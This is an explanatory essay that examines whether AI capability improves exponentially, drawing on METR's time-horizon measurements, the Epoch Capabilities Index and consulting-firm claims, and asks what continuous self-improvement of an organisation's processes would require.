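# Whether AI improvement is exponential, and what self-sustaining improvement of an organisation's processes would require

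## The claim and the premises it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds software for work that would otherwise take human thought, such as writing a program or settling a customer's complaint. AI systems have become far better at this work since 2023, and many people who build, sell or study them call the improvement exponential. Some executives and consultants reason that if the software inside an organisation keeps improving at that pace, the organisation's processes (how it pays invoices, plans production and answers customers) will start to improve continuously too, without anyone setting up a project to improve them.

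That step leads from a claim about software to a claim about organisations, and understanding both is easier with a few terms defined. A model is the program at the core of an AI system. It contains billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's output is good. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring output more likely. Reasoning models, which appeared in the autumn of 2024, have learned in this way to work through a problem step by step before answering. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a firm's order system, over many steps to finish a task. A benchmark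 is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models to compare them.

### From better AI to self-improving processes

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, bases the case for exponential progress on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the fall in a model's errors as its computing power, data and size increase. These laws, Amodei writes, "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". How fast capability grows each year therefore depends on how fast developers can pay for more computing power. Three months later, Amodei makes a stronger claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors.

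In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), the business-school professor Ethan Mollick writes that "we are living in an exponential". He cites figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the longest tasks that models can complete at least half the time. In 2024 these were tasks that take a person four minutes. By April 2026 they were tasks that take a person 17 hours, an increase of about eight doublings. Mollick also finds the progress uneven, with models going from terrible to superhuman at mathematics problems but remaining poor at long-form writing.

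The argument about organisations comes mostly from research and consulting firms. *AI Wakes The Sleeping Giant*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, starts from W. Edwards Deming and Joseph Juran, who taught twentieth-century manufacturers to improve a process through repeated measurement and correction. The analyst argues that in too many organisations these methods "devolved into bureaucratic rituals" that ran on stale data, and that AI agents can now revive them. One set of agents reads the records of daily operations, such as transactions, service tickets and logs, as they arrive and arranges them in a graph, a database of things and the relations between them. Other agents compare new entries with old ones, look for anomalies and feed suggestions back into operations, and the loop repeats. The analyst believes a reinforcing feedback loop is forming, comparable to the network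 effects of the early internet.

The claim depends mostly on the word "reinforcing". In a reinforcing loop, each gain makes the next one bigger or easier, which is how exponential growth arises. Many feedback loops don't work this way. A thermostat, for example, measures and corrects to keep the temperature steady. Forrester's analyst describes a loop that continually measures and corrects, but offers no evidence that one correction makes the next one easier.

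In *Decision 6*, a chapter of Bain's AI guide for chief executives, the consultants Elk, Whitten and colleagues propose a mechanism. They argue that a firm can feed what its agents encounter back into their behaviour "without waiting for a human review cycle", and that a shared memory lets each new agent start from what earlier agents learned. At Madrigal Pharmaceuticals, the agents' platform turns every failure in production into a new test case, and an expert who flags a flaw one week sees it corrected the next. At the e-commerce company Shopify, agents ran 400 experiments on a process that staff already considered well optimised, and one produced a meaningful gain. Elk and colleagues count this as a success because no human team would have had the time to find it, but it also suggests that there may be little left to find in a process that people have already tried to improve.

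Elk and colleagues then withdraw much of the stronger claim. They say that people still decide which lessons to act on and that the tools for the hardest parts do not fully exist. Until those tools do, "deliberate human work is what closes the loop". In the guide's conclusion, *Start Now*, they write that the compounding advantage "does not happen by accident".

In *Design Processes to Evolve with Emerging Technology*, published on the Harvard Business Review website on 30 January 2026, three executives of the consultancy Accenture want companies to move from "episodic change", meaning the occasional massive re-engineering project, to reinvention as "a continuous, core capability" (Sharma, Guan and Wilson, 2026). They recommend recording how work actually happens, trying out changes in a digital twin (a simulation that mirrors the real process), and letting agents run the result. A Unilever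 factory in India used a digital twin to raise its packaging experiments from two to thirty a year. BMW cut the validation of a new car model on its production lines from four weeks to three days. Testing became much faster at both companies, but staff still run the tests and judge the results, and Sharma and colleagues report a single jump in pace rather than a pace that keeps rising.

The firms behind these texts sell advice on the change they predict, and Bansal (2026), in *Next AI advantage will be continuous improvement*, writes as the founder of an AI company. The idea also predates the AI now used to support it. Mankins and Litré (2024), in *A New Model for Continuous Transformation*, argued for it on the ground that the business environment never stops changing. The consultancy BCG cites an earlier example, the experience curve. Early in the twentieth century, the cost of Ford's Model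 T fell by about 25% every time cumulative production doubled. This improvement was continuous, but at constant output it slows over time, because a factory needs one more year to double its first year's total, then two years for the next doubling, then four. Bain's *AI Enterprise Code Red* argues that AI has changed such curves, so that a firm's position now depends on how long and how fast it has been learning rather than on its size.

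### The view that AI is linear for firms

*AI is a Linear — Not Exponential — Technology*, an International Institute for Analytics essay from about 2019, states the opposite view most bluntly. It argues that AI improves "at a linear rate", because an exponential technology would have "already conquered the world" in the six decades since the field began. This doesn't follow mathematically, because a quantity that starts at a millionth of the level that matters and doubles every two years stays below 1% of that level for 26 years, then covers the remaining distance in about 13. The essay's main example, the driverless car that was always "just around the corner", is also out of date, since Sharma and colleagues now cite Waymo's fully autonomous cars as a working system.

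The essay's observations about firms have lasted better. AI supported single tasks, so an organisation needed a great many projects before its overall performance improved. In a 2017 Deloitte survey, 76% of US executives familiar with AI believed that it would substantially transform their companies within three years, but the essay's author saw "zero evidence" of change at that speed. That record is a reason for caution about the newer survey by Sharma and colleagues, in which 87% of more than 3,000 senior executives agreed that AI agents are bringing a new era of process transformation. Only 20% said that their own organisation was redesigning processes with AI at the core.

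Reports from 2026 still describe modest results. *Enterprises still chase incremental, not transformational, AI gains* (CIO, 2026) reports that Forrester judged internal productivity gains from AI to be "marginal, not material". Forrester's diagnosis is the title of its own piece, *The Real AI Bottleneck Is Organizational Reinvention, Not Computing Power*. *Turn Artificial Intelligence into Proprietary Intelligence* (Elk et al.) cites a Bain survey in which roughly 80% of chief executives were dissatisfied with the pace of their AI programmes.

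Continuous improvement professionals tend to see the causation in reverse, with good habits of improvement enabling an organisation to get value out of AI. Lean Competency System's *Continuous improvement is the missing operating system for AI* puts clear strategy, reliable data and committed leadership before any tool, and Microsoft's *Defining the future* describes continuous improvement as a discipline that staff apply to get value out of AI. On this account, an organisation without good habits of improvement should not expect AI to supply them.

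### Six premises

A steep curve for models and a shallow one for firms can both be real at the same time. To get from the one to the other, the claim needs six premises, and the sections that follow take them in this order:

1. AI capability grows exponentially.
2. The growth will go on.
3. It carries over from tests to real work.
4. People or software can recognise quickly whether a change to a process has improved it. After 400 experiments, somebody has to know whether the one winner was a gain or luck.
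5. The AI system can learn from the work, and has permission to change how the work runs.
6. The gains add up across the organisation, instead of disappearing into a queue at the next department.

The full claim needs all six premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold would be about 26%. The real premises are not independent, so this number only illustrates how a claim can be unlikely even when each of its premises is likely.

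Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. A factory can improve its processes every week without AI, as Deming's followers did, if its staff can recognise improvements, act on them and make them add up. Exponential AI would affect the pace of this improvement, but the improvement itself would depend on the staff's methods. A firm could also rent a model that doubles in ability every few months and see no improvement in its processes, because nobody can tell which changes helped or because the model isn't allowed to change the order system.

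### Four shapes of growth

In business writing, "exponential" often just means "dramatic". The business school IMD, for example, contrasts a "linear trap", in which a firm uses AI to score sales leads within its existing process, with an "exponential leap", in which an agent takes over the whole search for customers. The distinction between tuning a process and redesigning it is useful, but it doesn't involve a growth rate.

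In mathematics, linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each period, so its doubling time is constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. An S-curve starts out exponential, grows fastest at its inflection point, then levels off at a ceiling. The four quantities in this table all start at 1 and reach about 2 after one period.

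| Period | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (double) | Superexponential (each doubling takes 10% less time) | S-curve (ceiling at 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 29 | 14 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 415 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | about 39,700 | 72 |

The doubling times in the superexponential column are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. They sum to 10, so the quantity would have to double infinitely many times before period 10. No real quantity does that, so growth of this kind must slow or change form before a calculable date.

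On an ordinary vertical axis, equal distances represent equal differences, and linear growth makes a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as high as the step from 128 to 256. If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every d periods, its value after t periods is x₀ × 2^(t/d). The base-2 logarithm of that value is log₂ x₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. Exponential growth therefore makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth becomes less steep over time on this axis (the table's linear quantity doubles only 3.2 times in eight periods), superexponential growth bends upwards, and an S-curve is almost straight at first, then levels off towards its ceiling.

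In a popular version of the claim, *The Impact of Reasoning*, the investor Tunguz sees an "elbow" in AI performance data at October 2024, after which progress was "no longer linear but geometric" (exponential), and credits reasoning models. But any exponential curve seems to have an elbow on a linear axis, and rescaling the axis moves the elbow. A real change of pace shows up as a kink on a logarithmic axis, and even that may only mean that exponential growth got faster.

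Early data cannot separate the four shapes, because any two rising points fit all of them. By period 3 the linear quantity is at 4 and the exponential one at 8, a gap that is obvious if the measurements are good to within 10% but undetectable if they may be off by a factor of two. An exponential and an S-curve are hard to tell apart for longer. In the table, the percentage by which the S-curve falls short of the exponential is roughly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At period 3 it is at 7.5 out of 100 and about 7% short, and at period 6 it is at 39 and 39% short. A forecaster whose data come from the bottom tenth of an S-curve would need measurements accurate to better than 10% to detect the ceiling, let alone estimate where it is.

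## Time horizons, the main evidence for exponential growth

A percentage score on a fixed set of tasks cannot grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, because it measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and tasks can always be made longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that finding and its later updates hold up, the first of the six premises is true for at least one kind of work.

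### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks that range from trivial to very long. The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program could score each of them. One of the easiest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a file of commands). A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another, then write a program that does the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make an existing program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

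Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, then do the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks they had no timings and used researchers' estimates. The professionals generally get the same instructions as the models and know little or nothing else about the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new employee two hours, and a colleague who knows the code might need much less.

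Each model attempts the same tasks as an agent, with several runs per task (about eight in the original study). A threshold based on human performance turns every run into a success or a failure. METR then fits this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's probability of success and t is how long the task takes people. Each model has its own h and β, fitted to its successes and failures. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural ones, the formula becomes p = h/(h + t). A model with a horizon of 60 minutes would then succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

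Finally, METR plots log h for each leading model against the model's release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by b per day in natural logarithms, the doubling time is ln 2 / b days. Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the release dates are not used to estimate h. The method therefore doesn't force the points onto a line, so a close fit is a finding about the models.

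A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

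### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. A later revision of the paper adds OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, and estimates a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The oldest model in the data, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, so the data span almost twelve doublings.

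That range is wide enough to rule out linear growth. If the horizon had risen by the same number of minutes each year between GPT-2 and o3, GPT-4's horizon would have been more than an hour at its release in March 2023, but it was measured at about five minutes on the first suite. METR also tried a hyperbolic curve, which is superexponential, but the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. However, o3 lay further above the exponential trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), an early hint that growth had sped up.

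METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a revised task suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. On the revised suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' mostly rose, the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the first suite and 131 days on the revised one.

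By spring the best models were becoming too capable for this suite to measure well, too. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the suite were long enough for such a model to fail, so METR had little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable, and the 17 hours that Mollick cites for April 2026 is just above that limit. Small choices in the analysis had also begun to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

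*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November, which include new and harder tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

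| Suite | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite, 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Revised suite, 228 tasks, with first-suite horizons for the oldest models | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Revised suite, 228 tasks | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Revised suite, 228 tasks | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 suite | Public models up to November 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

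These figures don't fit a single exponential. Either the pace changed once, around 2024, or the doubling time has been shrinking all along, which would be superexponential growth. A single change fits the table better, because the doubling time in November 2026 was no shorter than METR's estimate for models released since 2024. This evidence is weak, though, because changing the task suite alone moved the estimate for models since 2023 by 34 days. A difference of about 20 days between two suites could easily come from the tasks.

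The pace has been hard to judge even for Cotra, who works at METR. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, although it comes from a different suite.

### Why horizons might grow exponentially

A simple calculation shows how small gains in reliability can double the length of task that a model completes. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the model must get every step right, and that each step succeeds with probability q, whatever happened before. The whole task then succeeds with probability qⁿ. Setting qⁿ = 0.5 and solving for n gives the 50% horizon in steps:

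n = ln 0.5 / ln q

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. The title refers to the mistake of judging progress by accuracy on single steps when the value lies in completing long tasks. At 99% accuracy per step, the horizon is 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. For small error rates, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an improvement from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon by halving the error rate, even though it looks negligible on a chart of accuracy.

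Under this formula, horizons grow exponentially if the error rate falls by the same proportion in each period, for instance by half every seven months. If the error rate fell by the same number of percentage points each year, it would approach zero on a fixed date and the horizon would grow superexponentially. If some errors could not be eliminated, the horizon would level off. With an error rate that never fell below 0.1%, for example, the horizon could not exceed 693 steps. The formula doesn't explain why errors should halve on a regular schedule, so the exponential trend remains an observation about the past.

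Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to METR's data without counting steps. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate therefore decays exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it must get through both days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life of 59 minutes corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2% per human minute, and a half-life of 27 hours would correspond to about 0.04%.

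Ord compared this decay curve with METR's by eye and found that it fitted METR's results about as well, better for some models and worse for others, even though it has only one adjustable number per model and METR's has two. Ord called the results suggestive. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later compared the two kinds of curve on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. Data of this kind can therefore support Ord's account without showing that METR's curve is wrong.

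Real agents also recover from some of their mistakes, which gives horizons a second way to grow. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps end the attempt, and the horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. Kwa and colleagues found signs of this in samples of failed runs. Repeating an action that didn't work caused 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early rather than from accumulating errors.

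Some models become more error-prone after making mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. Models that answered without reasoning first showed this effect, but when Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoned before each answer, its accuracy was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn. A rising error rate makes long tasks harder than the formula n = ln 0.5 / ln q implies, and preventing the rise would lengthen horizons even if first-step accuracy stayed the same. This may partly explain why growth was faster after reasoning models arrived.

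METR's results for GPT-5 fit a constant failure rate less well. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours, so if its failures occurred at random, it should complete each task of about that length in roughly half its runs. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Its success therefore depends largely on the particular task. Ord allows for this in a footnote, noting that tasks of the same length may have different failure rates, and that the average success rate across them then decays more slowly than any single exponential.

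The people in METR's study didn't follow the simple pattern either. They succeeded on about 50% of 90-minute tasks. Given that, a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better than agents at fixing their earlier mistakes. However, the people also differed in ability, and pooling strong and weak performers flattens the curve even if each person fails at a constant rate.

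### Horizons at 80% and 99% reliability

A 50% success rate is convenient to measure but too low for most work that nobody checks. In Ord's model, the horizon at success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about a third as long and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The table applies this formula to the 27-hour 50% horizon for November 2026. Its last column shows how long each stricter horizon would take to reach 27 hours if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

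| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length today | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 4.1 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 23 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 2.3 minutes | 34 months |

Ord used a seven-month doubling time, which put the delay for 99% reliability at about four years. In this model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, so the horizons should all grow at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same pace at the two success rates they could measure, with 80% horizons doubling every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207 days.

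The measured 80% horizons are between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons, whereas the rule predicts about a third. The difference grows at higher success rates. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's curve puts the 99% horizon at about one two-hundredth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to eight minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a handful of broken tasks could distort the result.

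Even the 80% horizons are less informative than they seem. METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately. When a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if it has not become worse at any task. The re-analysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. A firm that wants to know how reliably an agent would run one of its processes would learn more from testing the agent on that process many times, especially since GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most of the tasks near its limit.

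### How well the trend survives re-analysis

Errors in the human timings affect horizons much more than doubling times. Suppose METR's professionals were all twice as slow as they should have been. Every task would look twice as long and every model's horizon would double. On a logarithmic chart, every point would move up by the same distance, so the slope and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors in the choice of tasks have a similar effect. A suite with unusually easy tasks raises all models' horizons together, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one model's horizon.

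*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how far this protection goes. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it may be based on a few attempts or an estimate. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times throughout the calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

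One of these errors probably makes models look weaker than they are. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR estimated how long the tasks take from the successes alone. Failed attempts suggest that a task was harder than the successful times indicate. When ErnestScribbler took them into account, the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

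Errors that vary with task length can distort the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for long tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and true growth is faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. A check by Kwa and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, shows how large such an effect could be. The trend there was also exponential, but the doubling time was about 70 days, about half the 143 days that the same method gave for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, are too low especially for the easier repairs. That would shrink the horizons of early models and exaggerate the growth.

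Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They re-analysed the revised suite, using 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. For most lengths, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of that time, as METR assumes, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially; whether hours are a fair unit of capability is a separate question.

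Their result does change how to interpret the growth from 2023 to early 2025. On the revised suite, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of 60 minutes, so models crossed most of the flat stretch in that time, and some of the growth took less improvement than the chart suggests. The flat stretch cannot explain the growth that followed, because difficulty does rise with length in that later range. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies a doubling time of less than four months. That comparison is uncertain because few long tasks have been timed, which leaves a confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 170 to 729 minutes.

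*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the results from the revised suite and finds that they describe the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future. METR favoured the exponential after comparing it with only two alternatives, on data that ended in March 2025. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring that forward to about September 2027, a return to seven months would put it in mid-2028, and a curve that levels off might never reach it.

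## Whether AI capability has a scale on which growth can be measured

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on dozens of benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. METR's time horizons grew exponentially over the same period. Both measures cover largely the same models, so the same progress can be cited as evidence of linear or exponential improvement, depending on which measure is used.

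Whether growth in AI capability can be measured depends on what the numbers on the vertical axis mean. An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Sorting days into cold, mild and hot, for example, doesn't show whether the step from cold to mild is bigger than the step from mild to hot. On an interval scale such as Celsius, one unit means the same amount everywhere, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100 kelvin.

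An ordinal scale is enough to show that one model is better than another. Showing that progress is linear or speeding up requires an interval scale, because it involves comparing the sizes of steps, and showing that it is exponential requires a ratio scale, because it involves comparing ratios. Task length in minutes is a ratio scale, but the ECI is an interval scale at best, because its makers chose its zero for convenience.

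### How the ECI is built

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of school mathematics problems and 1% on a mock version of a demanding American mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock competition and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder test. None of the three tests measures the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 well. However, other models have middling scores on two tests of neighbouring difficulty, and these overlaps make it possible to combine the tests into a single scale.

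The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted one formula to all the scores at once:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it depends on the mix of questions, as the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. If a thousand questions are all about equally difficult, they separate models near that level sharply but cannot separate much weaker or much stronger ones, while varying their difficulty covers a wider range with less precision.

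Suppose that α is 1 and two models score 88% and 27% on the same benchmark. The first model lies 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since σ(2) is 0.88, and the second lies 1 unit below it, since σ(−1) is 0.27, so the models are 3 units apart. This distance is inferred rather than measured, and it depends on the assumption that scores rise with capability along this particular curve, which the table shows in steps of one unit.

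| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain over the row above | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | | 0.14 |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 20 |

The same progress can look linear, S-shaped or exponential, depending on how it is measured. If a model family gains one unit of capability a year, its capability plotted over time is a straight line and its score is an S-curve, while its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

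Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The fit has no unique solution, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling both while halving every slope. They therefore fixed one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index stretches and shifts the scale so that the same two models score 130 and 150. GPT-5 is 46% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale and 15% above it on the public one, and neither percentage is meaningful. However, if one gap in capability is twice as large as another on the original scale, it is also twice as large on the public one.

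The formula also simplifies capability by treating it as a single quantity. Claude models do better than it predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still explains about 81% of the variation on average.

### Converting the index into hours

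To give the units a meaning, Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and kept the rest to check it. The line fitted well (R² = 0.85) and gives this conversion, with the horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, compared with the roughly five minutes METR measured on its first suite. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, compared with a measured 138 minutes.

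The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's rise multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, with a range of 5 to 12 across the confidence interval. Linear growth in capability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, which doubles about every four months, although the paper's main text rounds this to five months.

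The two charts that seemed to contradict each other therefore show one trend in different units. METR's formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. When Epoch AI launched the public index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the 131 days that METR estimated for models released since 2023.

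### Exponential curves on percentage scores

Many charts of AI progress show the percentage of questions a model gets right, and some people fit exponential curves to these percentages. Mollick did so for four benchmarks in the essay *The Shape of the Thing*. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects that scores on all four cannot exceed 100%, whereas an exponential curve grows without limit. For GDPval, which compares models' work with that of human experts, Mollick's curve was based on five models and doubled every 237 days. It predicted a score of 87% on 5 March 2026, when the newest model scored 83%, and it passes 100% around 21 April.

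The curves also fitted the existing data poorly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the curve was too high for each of the latest eight models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in between, which suggests it has the wrong shape. Mollick had conceded in a social media post that the improvement was "technically" logistic (an S-curve), but the essay did not mention this.

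The post is right about the curves, but it also concludes that the charts, taken at face value, are evidence of slowing improvement in AI, which doesn't follow. In the table above, capability rises by one unit per row, yet the gains in score shrink from 23 points to 15 and then to 7, because the model has fewer wrong answers left to correct. The growing gains at the start of such a chart are no better as evidence of acceleration, because in the table they rise from 15 points to 23 while capability grows at the same pace.

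### The argument that capability has no good scale

The most thorough criticism of all these charts is *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026). Lewis argues that every existing measure captures something related to AI capability, but that the relation could be nonlinear in any number of ways. If so, the measures can show which model is more capable, but not whether capability grows linearly, exponentially or in some other way.

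Test scores are the simplest case. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better. The ends of the scale rarely correspond to complete inability or complete mastery. How much a gain in score matters also depends on the task. An autopilot that gives the correct control inputs 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all its value comes from getting the last fraction of a per cent right. An AI that attempts scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even with a low success rate, and later improvements would matter less.

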